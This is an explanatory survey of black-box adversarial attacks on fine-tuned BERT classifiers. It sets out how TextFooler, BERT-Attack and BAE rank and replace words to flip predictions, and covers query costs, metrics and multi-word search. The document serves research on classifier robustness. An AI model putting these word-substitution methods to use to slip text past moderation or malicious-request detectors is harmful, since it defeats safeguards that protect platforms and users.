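# Black-box adversarial attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers and the effect of multi-word edits

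## What is a black-box attack on a fine-tuned BERT classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative. An adversarial attack rewords a text so that the classifier gets its class wrong but a human reader would still get it right. In a black-box attack, the attacker works only from the classifier's outputs, without access to its parameters or its gradients, the derivatives that show how the output would respond to small changes inside the network. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT scored "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but as negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect".

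Platforms use text classifiers to moderate content and detect misinformation, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *SEP-Attack* (2026), so a reliable way to evade them by rewording text is a security problem. Most of the central results on BERT date from 2019 to 2022, when it was among the strongest models for classification. Far larger models have since overtaken it, but researchers still build and attack BERT classifiers. *WADBERT* (2026), for instance, presents a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests whose accuracy after attack was between 63.23% and 83.92%.

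### BERT and fine-tuning

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT at Google. The model takes in text as sub-word tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, with frequent words kept whole and rarer words split into several pieces. Every input starts with a classification token, and if the input is a pair of texts, a separator token goes between them. Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers recomputes every vector from all the others, to its left and to its right. The base version, the usual target in attack research, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters.

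Before fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them from their context. Because the mask token never appears in the later classification task, they used it to hide only 80% of the picked tokens, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. The result is a masked language model, which takes a sentence with a gap and returns a probability for each token that might fill it. Attackers also use such models to find fluent replacement words.

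Fine-tuning turns the pre-trained network into a classifier. The developer adds one new layer, a matrix W with a row for each of the K classes, and multiplies it with C, the final vector of the classification token. The softmax function converts the K results into probabilities that sum to one, softmax(CWᵀ), and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training on labelled examples then adjusts W and all of BERT's parameters together. Devlin and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, and their base model reached 93.5% accuracy on the film-review dataset SST-2 and 84.6% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. C depends on every token in the text, so changing any single word can shift all K probabilities, and the attacker looks for the changes that shift them furthest.

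### The attack as a formal problem

Let x = w₁ … wₙ be a text of n words with the true label y, and let f be the victim model, the classifier under attack. The attacker starts from a text that the victim classifies correctly, so f(x) = y, and looks for a text x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y, Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, and h(x′) = y.

Sim is a measure of similarity between two texts, ε is the minimum similarity the attacker sets, and h(x′) is the label a human reader would give x′. The first two conditions follow *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the single-word attack TextFooler. That paper also requires that human judgements of the text stay the same and that it read as natural, grammatical language. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) includes the unchanged human judgement in its definition of a valid example.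 *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) adds two budgets, a maximum share of words changed and a maximum number of queries. A query is one text submitted to the victim and the output it returns.

No program can check during the search whether a human reader would give the edited text its original label, a condition called label preservation. Attack software checks similarity instead, which is an imperfect substitute. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. If the first sentence describes a kid in a red hat running, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not. "Kid" and "girl" are close in meaning, yet a victim model that changes its answer after this substitution has not made a mistake. An attack's automatic scores therefore don't establish whether its edits preserve the label.

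An attack that only has to satisfy f(x′) ≠ y is untargeted, because any wrong class will do. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class t. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) maximise 1 − P(y | x′) for an untargeted attack and P(t | x′) for a targeted one, where P is the probability that the victim assigns. The two aims are the same when there are only two classes, since only one class is wrong. If the classes are four news topics, an attacker who must get a sports story classified as business has fewer ways to succeed than one who can accept any wrong topic. Most published attacks on classifiers are untargeted.

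### What the attacker can see

Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data but receives the predicted class and confidence scores for every text submitted, which makes theirs a score-based attack. If one replacement lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.80, the attacker knows that it helped and can build on it, even though the predicted class has not changed. In a label-only attack (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based"), the attacker would see the same class before and after that replacement and learn only that the text has not yet crossed the boundary between classes.

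An attacker may also have access only to substitute models, which are other classifiers trained for a similar task. The attacker prepares rewordings on these substitutes and hopes they fool the victim too. The attack of Liu, Xu and colleagues runs its whole search on a weighted group of substitutes and selects a final set of rewordings. The attack succeeds if any of them changes the victim's prediction. Rewordings that weren't designed to transfer to another model do so less well. Jin and colleagues gave BERT reworded IMDB film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, and BERT classified 90.2% of them correctly. Transfer was stronger on short entailment pairs, where BERT correctly classified 67.7% of those that had fooled InferSent, an older sentence-encoder model.

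A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its gradients, but can't use them on text the same way as on images. An attacker can change each pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises the victim's error, and the result is still an image. BERT converts each token into a vector and the gradient with respect to that vector exists, but a small step along it normally lands at a point that corresponds to no token. HotFlip, a white-box method from 2017, therefore uses the gradient only to select a swap, as *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language models, describes. If e_a is the vector of the current token, e_b that of a possible replacement and ∇L the gradient of the victim's loss at that position, the estimated increase in loss from the swap is (e_b − e_a) · ∇L. This linear estimate is reliable only for short steps, and the distance between two words is seldom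 short, so the attacker still has to run the model on the altered text to check the effect. Two models' tokenizers may also split the same replacement word into different pieces, which Liu, Xu and colleagues give as a reason why gradient methods from image research don't carry over to text attacks that use substitute models.

### The four components of an attack

Morris and colleagues observed that published attacks on language models share most of their parts, so they designed TextAttack, a software library for such attacks, to divide every attack into four components.

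The goal function determines whether x′ counts as a success and usually also scores how close it comes. For an untargeted attack, the score rises as the probability of the correct class falls. The constraints are rules that the altered text must satisfy, such as a minimum similarity to the original, a ban on changing function words like "the", a requirement that each replacement be the same part of speech as the original word, or a cap on the share of words changed. The transformation generates possible alterations using synonyms from a thesaurus, near neighbours in a word-vector space, or the predictions of a masked language model, as in BERT-Attack. Each replacement that the attack may try at a given position is called a candidate.

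The search method decides which alterations to try and in what order, since there are usually too many combinations to test them all. Liu, Lu and colleagues describe a word-substitution attack as choosing at most one candidate for each word. With 50 candidates for each of five words, there are 51⁵, or about 345 million, possible texts. A common method ranks the words by importance score, which is how much the correct class's probability falls when a word is deleted or masked, and then changes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked.

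The division helps show when comparing two attacks is unfair. Morris and colleagues' settings for BERT-Attack and for BAE, another attack that takes its candidates from a masked language model, use the same kind of transformation and search but very different constraints. BAE must keep a sentence-similarity score of about 0.94 within a 15-word window, while BERT-Attack needs only 0.2 over the whole text and may change up to 40% of the words. If BERT-Attack flips more predictions, its looser constraints may be the only reason. For this reason, the current documentation of TextAttack, which covers 24 attacks, advises against comparing them with their default settings.

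### How researchers measure an attack

After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack produces a wrong prediction. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%. BERT had therefore classified 970 reviews correctly before the attack and 66 after it, so the attack flipped 904, and its success rate was 904 / 970, or 93.2%. Subtracting 6.6 from 100 would give 93.4%, which wrongly counts the 30 reviews that BERT had already misclassified as successes. This error is larger when the victim is less accurate to begin with. On MNLI, where accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%, the correct success rate is 88.7%, while subtracting from 100 gives 90.4%.

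Modification rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. For replacements that leave the number of words alone, Chen and colleagues compute it by comparing the two texts position by position:

Pert(x, x′) = (1/n) · (number of positions i where wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ).

The modification rate is an average over successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult texts can have a lower rate than one that succeeds on them by changing more words. In the Yelp experiment the rate was 13.9%, or roughly 21 words in a review of average length. When an attack changes the number of words in a text, researchers use word edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Lei and colleagues use a normalised version.

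Query count is the number of texts submitted to the victim per attack. Jin and colleagues needed 827 queries on average for a Yelp review and 78 for an MNLI pair. Query counts are comparable only between attackers with the same access. *WADBERT* includes a gradient-based attack in its tests and warns that this attack's query count is not directly comparable with those of the black-box attacks, because each gradient supplies information that a black-box attacker would need queries to obtain.

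Sentence-encoder similarity is the usual automatic check on meaning. A separate network, most often the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Yelp rewordings averaged 0.74. *WADBERT* reports that BERT-Attack's altered web requests scored 0.92 and 0.97 on its two datasets, but cautions that a high score does not guarantee that a request is valid or would still do harm.

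An attack can usually do better on one measure by doing worse on another, so a success rate alone can hide its drawbacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tests GAversary, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm, on BERT and two older networks. GAversary lowered accuracy more than BAE and one other attack did, but it typically changed just under twice as many words, and it needed nearly twice as many queries as BAE.

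### The recurring datasets

Five datasets have remained in common use through several generations of attacks. *PivotAttack* (2026), for example, still uses Yelp, SST-2 and MNLI, with BERT as a victim model.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 (Jin and colleagues), 130 (Lei and colleagues), 133 (Chen and colleagues) |
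| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 215 (Jin and colleagues) |
| AG News | Topic of news items: world, sport, business, science and technology | 4 | 43 (Jin and colleagues), 46 (Lei and colleagues) |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 2 | 8 (Chen and colleagues) |
| MNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither | 3 | 23 and 11 for the two sentences (Lei and colleagues) |

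The figure for SST-2 is probably so low because its training set contains many sentence fragments. The percentage of words changed depends on text length, since one word is 12.5% of an eight-word text but less than 1% of a typical Yelp review. For sentence pairs, it also depends on which sentence the attacker may alter. Lei and colleagues attack the longer sentence of each pair, whereas the average of 11 words that Jin and colleagues give for MNLI matches the shorter one.

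### Two senses of "multi-word"

In papers, changing several words can mean either of two things. A scattered substitution makes several single-word replacements at separate positions in one text. A span edit replaces a run of adjacent words in a single operation, possibly with a run of a different length.

A film-review sentence from Jin and colleagues can illustrate both scattered substitutions and span edits. The original reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their attack, here against a recurrent network, flipped the predicted sentiment by changing "contrived" to "engineered", "situations" to "circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". This is a scattered substitution, even though two of the words are adjacent, because the attack chose a substitute for each word separately. A hypothetical span edit would replace "estranged from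 reality" with "cut off from the real world" in one step.

Which of the two versions changes the sentence less depends on whether one counts operations or words. The scattered substitution took three operations and has a word edit distance of three, a quarter of the sentence's twelve words. The span edit took one operation but has a word edit distance of five, because the new phrase keeps only "from" and is three words longer than the original. A claim that multi-word edits need "fewer changes" can therefore be true for operations even when it is false for words.

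Some attacks fall between these two cases. CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), has three actions, each of which introduces one new token. Replace swaps one token for another. Merge replaces two adjacent tokens with one, which makes it the smallest kind of span edit. Insert adds a token, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend". A Merge or an Insert shifts every later word to a new position, so a position-by-position comparison would count most of the remaining text as changed.

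## How does an attacker find and replace single words without gradients?

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still rank a text's words by importance score and replace them in that order. Three attacks from 2019 and 2020, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE, do this in much the same loop:

1. Submit the original text and record the probability of its correct class.
2. Delete or mask each word in turn, submit each damaged text, and record the fall in that probability.
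3. Rank the words by the size of the fall and strike function words off the list.
4. Take the highest-ranked word and generate candidates to replace it.
5. Discard the candidates that break the attack's constraints.
6. Submit the text with each remaining candidate in place. If one changes the predicted class, stop. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability most and go back to step 4 with the next word.

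The attacks differ mainly in steps 4 and 5.

### The importance score and the cost in queries

Let F_y(x) be the probability that the victim gives to the correct class y, and let x∖i be the text without its i-th word. In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues define the importance of the word as

I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖i).

Sometimes the deletion alone makes the victim predict another class, ȳ. They then add the rise in that class's probability:

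I(wᵢ) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖i)] + [F_ȳ(x∖i) − F_ȳ(x)].

With two classes, the extra term never changes the ranking, because a deletion that flips the prediction already lowers the original class's probability more than any deletion that doesn't. The term can change the ranking when there are four news topics. For example, deleting one word might leave "sport" at 0.40 and still in the lead, while deleting another leaves it at 0.45 but behind "business" at 0.50. The first word ranks higher by the fall in probability alone, but the second will usually rank higher under the extended formula.

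The ranking costs one query per word, plus one for the original text. If the attack then works through m words and tries K candidates for each, the total is about

Q ≈ 1 + n + mK,

and at worst, when it has to try every word, 1 + n(K + 1). For a Yelp review of 152 words and 50 candidates per word, the worst case is 7,753 queries. TextFooler changed about 21 words in such a review, which would give roughly 1,200. The 827 queries that Jin and colleagues measured are fewer because many words have less than 50 acceptable candidates. A search that tried every candidate at every position before each change would need about 7,600 queries for its first replacement alone.

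When an attack succeeds after a few changes, ranking the words can take more queries than replacing them. BERT-Attack needed 273 queries on average for Yelp reviews of 157 words, and probably used more than half of them for ranking. Ghosh and Rusert, in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024), use fewer queries by deleting half of the text at a time and continuing with whichever half matters more. This finds one influential word in a text of n words with about 2 log₂ n queries, or 15 for a text of 152 words. However, the method can miss the most important word, and each further word needs its own search. Against BERT on Yelp, it saved 72 queries per attack, or 32%, but its success rate was 5 percentage points lower.

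Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, lose less attack success by deleting whole sentences first and then testing single words inside the most influential sentence. They report using up to 25.82% fewer queries, but their example, a drop from 484 queries to 362, is a comparison with BinarySelect. Compared with ordinary word-by-word ranking on the same IMDB reviews, the method reduced queries from 425 to 362, or 15%, with a success rate of 98% instead of 99%. The attacked model was DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. Against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the same version of the method used only one query fewer out of 303. It is therefore still hard to use far fewer queries than word-by-word ranking without lowering the success rate.

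### A short review worked through

This example applies TextFooler's rules to invented scores and candidate words. The victim model gives the review "A warm film with superb acting" a 0.96 probability of being positive.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| warm | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.58 | 0.38 |
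| acting | 0.91 | 0.05 |

After removing "a" and "with", the attacker is left with "superb", "warm", "acting" and "film", in that order. The nearest neighbours of "superb" are "excellent", "magnificent", "outstanding" and "superbly". The part-of-speech check removes "superbly" because it is an adverb. With the other three, the classifier's probability for the original class is 0.94, 0.89 and 0.72, respectively. None of them flips the prediction, so the attacker keeps "outstanding", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "warm".

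For "warm", the candidates are "cosy", "balmy", "toasty" and "hot". Suppose "hot" fails the sentence-similarity check. With "outstanding" already in place, "cosy" gives 0.61, "balmy" 0.44 and "toasty" 0.33, so the last two flip the label. TextFooler now changes its criterion and picks the successful candidate that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If that is "balmy", the result is "A balmy film with outstanding acting", which the victim classifies as negative.

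The attack replaced two of the six words and used 13 queries: one for the original, six for the ranking and three for each replaced word. It scored the importance of "warm" before replacing "superb" and did not update that score afterwards, which can lead the search to the wrong word.

### How much the ranking contributes

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing it with a random order while keeping the share of changed words the same. On MR, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with the ranking, but only to 68.3% with the random order. The corresponding accuracies were 12.5% and 80.8% on AG News, and 4.0% and 59.2% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for textual entailment.

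The ranking seems indispensable here because the number of changes is fixed. An attacker who can keep changing words will eventually reach the important ones in any order. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several orders without such a cap. It tested attacks on BERT on Yelp, with replacement words from three sources: neighbours in a word-vector space, the thesaurus WordNet, and HowNet, a lexicon that describes each word by basic units of meaning. Each cell below gives the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

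| Order in which the attack changes words | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| By fall after deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| By fall after swapping in an "unknown word" token | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| By fall weighted with the best candidate's effect | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Random | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |

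Ranking words by deleting each one gave nearly the same results as masking each one with a token. Attacking words in random order lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points with HowNet but almost not at all with WordNet, and it always used fewer queries because the attacker skipped the ranking. The source of the candidate replacements and the constraints on them mattered far more than the order.

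The weighted order comes from an attack called PWWS. PWWS multiplies a word's importance by the largest drop in the correct label's probability that any of its candidates can produce, because an important word may have no substitute that lowers that probability much. On the short MR sentences with HowNet candidates, this order raised the success rate from 53.6% to 73.6%. It also raised the number of queries from 59 to 205, because the attacker has to test candidates for every word before changing any.

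Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found that word ranking had an intermediate effect on MNLI. Replacing the most important words first reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.9%, with 8.8% of the words changed. A random order reduced it to 20.2% with 12.2% changed, and starting with the least important words reduced it to 27.2% with 15.0% changed. On this evidence, ranking mostly reduces the number of edits an attack needs, which decides whether the attack succeeds when few edits are allowed.

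### TextFooler

TextFooler gets its candidate replacements from a table of counter-fitted word vectors. Ordinary word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, even antonyms such as "cheap" and "expensive". Counter-fitting uses dictionaries to adjust the finished vectors, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. Jin and colleagues take up to 50 of a word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space and require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A larger number or a lower threshold would give the attack more candidates, but the added ones would be further from the original meaning.

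The part-of-speech check depends on an automatic tagger and misses some errors. In one case, it allowed "motorcycle" to replace "biking" in "A man with headphones is biking", because "biking" can be a noun.

TextFooler also needs the sentence-similarity check, which uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, because each word has the same vector in every sentence. The neighbours of "place" include both "spot" and "mise", and those of "expressive" include both "affective" and "diction". In Jin and colleagues' examples, the attack chose "spot" and "affective" with the check and "mise" and "diction" without it. The check can still let errors through, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is a neighbour of "show" in the sense of "prove".

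The pseudocode compares each new version with the current, already altered text, while the written description compares it with the original. Under the pseudocode's rule, every step may pass even though the text drifts far from the original over twenty replacements.

Turning off the similarity check makes the attack stronger by every measure except similarity. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 13.6% to 11.2%, the share of changed words from 6.1% to 4.0%, the number of queries from 1,134 to 884, and the similarity score from 0.86 to 0.82. On MR, accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and similarity from 0.65 to 0.58. The comparison with BERT-Attack has to account for the effect of this check.

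### BERT-Attack

A fixed synonym table lists the same replacements for a word whichever sense the sentence uses. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a table may offer "broke" for "poor". A masked language model would be more likely to suggest "terrible" because it uses the whole sentence as context. Both BERT-Attack and BAE use the original pre-trained BERT in this way to attack a fine-tuned BERT.

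Li and colleagues mask words only to rank them. They rank by the victim's logit, its raw score for a class before the softmax, and keep only a set percentage of the most important words. To generate candidates, they feed the unmasked text to the masked language model and take its K most probable tokens at each position. They justify this with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attacker masks "cat", then "dog" fits just as well, and the remaining text doesn't indicate which animal was there. If "cat" stays visible, it influences the predictions at its own position, which tend to stay closer to its meaning.

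Leaving the words visible also saves computation, because one run of the model gives candidates for every position, whereas hiding each word separately would take one run per word. These runs happen on the attacker's own machine and do not count as queries to the victim.

Rare words are harder to replace because BERT splits them into sub-word pieces. If a word has t pieces, the masked language model returns K predictions for each, which gives K^t possible combinations. Li and colleagues used K = 48, which gives 2,304 combinations for two pieces, 110,592 for three and more than five million for four. They run the combinations through the masked language model, measure the perplexity of each (lower perplexity means the model assigns the sequence a higher probability, a sign that it is more fluent), and keep the best K as whole-word candidates. The search requires no queries to the victim model,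 but it can take a lot of computing time.

Skipping the words that BERT splits would avoid the problem but slightly weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues skipped them, accuracy after the attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp, and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI, where they were altering the longer sentence of each pair. Sub-word search added little time on IMDB, where the attack took 16.0 seconds per text with it and 14.2 without. But the TextAttack library's version of BERT-Attack uses only 8 candidates by default to keep the running time manageable, which reduces the search for a word split into three pieces to 512 combinations. Results from this default version therefore don't replicate the 2020 attack.

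The rest of the procedure is simpler than TextFooler's. BERT-Attack drops function words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms from the candidates, and it stops at the first candidate that flips the label. It does not check parts of speech or run a sentence encoder during the search, although Li and colleagues filter out finished texts below a similarity threshold. Some of their successful attacks changed a single word. Replacing "story" with "plot" in a long negative film review made BERT classify it as positive, and replacing "highly recommend" with "inordinately recommend" made it classify a favourable review as negative.

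The table compares the two attacks on fine-tuned BERT, using Li and colleagues' figures for both. Their figures for TextFooler on Yelp differ slightly from those Jin and colleagues reported. The attacks altered the second, shorter sentence of each pair in SNLI and MNLI. "Fake news" is a set of news articles, averaging 885 words, that the victim model classifies as real or fake.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, BERT-Attack | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, BERT-Attack |
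|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 4.1% | 743 | 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1,134 | 454 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 357 | 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 4,403 | 1,558 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% | 12.4% | 60 | 16 |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 78 | 19 |

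Li and colleagues summarise their results as an average accuracy after attack below 10%, with less than 10% of the words changed. The average across these six datasets and a second version of MNLI is 9.3%, but three of the four classification datasets are above 10%, and the four together average 10.7%. The short entailment sentences lower the overall average. When Li and colleagues altered the longer sentence of each pair instead, BERT's accuracy after attack was 16.1% on SNLI and 11.9% on MNLI, and the overall average rose to 12.0%. The share of changed words also exceeds 10% on AG News and SNLI, but on Yelp it is 4.1%, which is only six or seven words per review.

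Both attacks were less effective on the fake-news articles than on the other datasets. Jin and colleagues noticed that TextFooler could easily make the victim model classify a real article as fake, but the reverse was much harder.

Masked prediction does seem to give BERT-Attack better candidates than TextFooler's, but the table overstates how much better they are. Looser constraints could explain most of the difference in accuracy and words changed. On IMDB, TextFooler without its similarity check reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.2% by changing 4.0% of the words, about the same as BERT-Attack's 11.4% and 4.4%. Looser constraints don't explain the whole advantage, though. BERT-Attack's texts kept a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the unchecked TextFooler's, and it used half as many queries. On MNLI, TextFooler still changed 14.5% of the words without the check.

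A larger BERT was not much safer. BERT-Attack reduced the 24-layer model's accuracy from 97.9% to 8.2% on Yelp and from 98.2% to 12.4% on IMDB.

### Why masked prediction can propose antonyms

Garg and Ramakrishnan use the example "the food was good". If an attacker masks "good", BERT may predict "bad", which fits both the grammar and the subject. In pre-training, BERT learned to give the hidden word a high probability. Many sentences about food end in "good" or "bad", so a well-trained model has to give both words a high probability. The model has no access to the hidden word, and the training objective doesn't measure whether a prediction has the same meaning.

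The attack loop makes the problem worse because it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct class's probability. In a positive review, this tends to be an antonym of the word of praise, even if only one of fifty candidates is an antonym. The victim model then predicts "negative" for a text that has become negative, and the attack software counts this as a success.

Li and colleagues reduce the risk by leaving the original word visible, and both their attack and BAE filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks using word vectors adjusted for synonymy. Li and colleagues concede that their candidates can still be antonyms or words unrelated to the original. Neither attack applies this filter to other tasks, where a substitute can change a sentence's meaning without being an antonym. In one of Li and colleagues' entailment examples, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies".

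*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* gives recent examples from BAE and two other attacks. BAE turned "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of film-making into a "short" one. All three attacks replaced proper names with others of the same kind, such as "Melbourne" with another Australian city. Two of them take their replacements from word vectors, so the weakness is not limited to masked language models. Any method that learns only from context treats words that occur in the same contexts as interchangeable.

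### BAE and its insertions

Like TextFooler, BAE ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. It then masks the chosen word and takes BERT's 50 best predictions for the gap. BAE reruns the masked language model on the current text for each word, so earlier replacements affect later candidates, whereas BERT-Attack computes its candidates once from the original text. The edited sentence must have a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, and a replacement must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces.

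Garg and Ramakrishnan also let the attack add words. The attacker places a mask to the left or right of an important word and fills it with a word from the same model. The new word changes the context in which the victim model processes its neighbour. They test four modes: BAE-R only replaces, BAE-I only inserts, BAE-R/I either replaces or inserts at each word, whichever is more damaging, and BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it.

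One example is the positive sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises." The replacement mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", and the insertion mode produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT classified both as negative, although two of the three inserted words are positive.

This table gives fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on four sentiment datasets in their tests.

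| Dataset | Before | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |

These figures are not comparable with those for TextFooler and BERT-Attack in the earlier table. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test sets here each have 100 sentences, averaging 10 to 18 words, so the gap between 27% and 31% on Yelp is only four sentences. TextFooler also did much worse here than in its own paper, leaving BERT at 30.7% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%. The MR row is the most reliable because it covers more than a thousand test sentences.

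Inserting words worked better than replacing them on all four datasets, and on the three others that Garg and Ramakrishnan tried. On MR, 24.3% of the test sentences were flipped by the attack that could do either but not by replacement alone, and 12.9% were flipped by that attack but not by insertion alone. For 5.7%, the attack needed both operations in the same sentence. The two operations seem to exploit partly different weaknesses.

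Insertions also scored higher than replacements on similarity (0.958 against 0.871 on MR). The difference is partly due to the measure, since an insertion keeps every original word in its original order. Human readers found texts that combined both operations less natural than texts with replacements alone.

BAE's replacement mode was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the victim and the masked language model are too similar because both started from the same parameters, so the substitutes that the masked model ranks highest may barely change the victim's internal vectors. BERT-Attack's results make this doubtful, since it also used BERT against BERT and did better than TextFooler on most datasets. BAE's stricter filters are a more likely cause.

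Garg and Ramakrishnan plot attack success against a cap on the share of words changed for TREC, a set of short questions sorted by type. BERT and the two older classifiers held up fairly well when the attacks could change at most 20% of the words. Raising the cap beyond 40 to 50%, which is three or four words in these questions, helped the attacks little. They do not report query counts or the average share of words changed.

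The 2026 *Vulnerability* experiments tested BAE only in its replacement mode, the one mode TextAttack implements. On MR, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 36.5%, using 63 queries per text and changing 13.7% of the words. On AG News, it lowered accuracy only from 95.1% to 81.6%, with 123 queries per text and 7.3% of the words changed. These drops correspond to success rates of 57% and 14%. TextFooler's original result on AG News corresponds to a success rate of 87%, but it changed 22.0% of the words and accepted texts with an average similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.93 for BAE. Most of the gap between the two attacks' success rates on AG News probably comes from the different limits on how each could change the text.

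All three attacks are still used to test new classifiers and defences, partly for practical reasons. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) chose TextFooler and two other attacks because they were well established, and noted that TextAttack offered limited support for newer ones. In *WADBERT*, the detector of malicious web requests, TextFooler needed more queries than BAE's replacement mode on one dataset and fewer on the other. The number of queries an attack needs on film reviews is therefore a poor guide to how many it needs on a different kind of text.

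## How does an attacker choose which combination of words to change?

The single-word attacks of 2019 and 2020 rank a text's words once and then change them in that order. But most texts need several changes, and how much one replacement lowers the correct class's probability depends on which words the attacker has already replaced. Finding a good scattered substitution is therefore a combinatorial search, in which the attacker chooses a set of positions and a candidate for each one.

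A word with S possible substitutes can take S + 1 forms, counting the original. A text of n such words therefore has

(S + 1)ⁿ − 1

altered versions, as Yoo and colleagues point out. With ten words and five substitutes for each, that is 60,466,175. Far fewer of these texts contain only a few changes. The number with exactly k changed words is C(n, k) · Sᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k positions out of n. The ten-word sentence has 50 versions with one change, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three, so an attacker could submit every version with one or two changes. A Yelp review of 152 words has 286,900 versions with two changes, which is too many to try.

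### Why a fixed ranking wastes edits

In this invented example, a text has three words that matter, A, B and C, each with one substitute. There are two classes, so the prediction flips when the correct class's probability falls below 0.50.

| Words replaced | Probability of the correct class | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.12 |
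| A and B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A, B and C | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An attacker who ranks the words by their separate effects changes A, then B, then C, and needs all three edits. An attacker who measures B and C again after changing A finds that changing C now lowers the probability to 0.45, while changing B lowers it only to 0.60. This attacker changes C and needs only two edits. Both attackers use six queries if they rank the words by trying the actual substitutes. The first attacker could find out that B was unnecessary by restoring the changed words one at a time, which would take up to three more queries.

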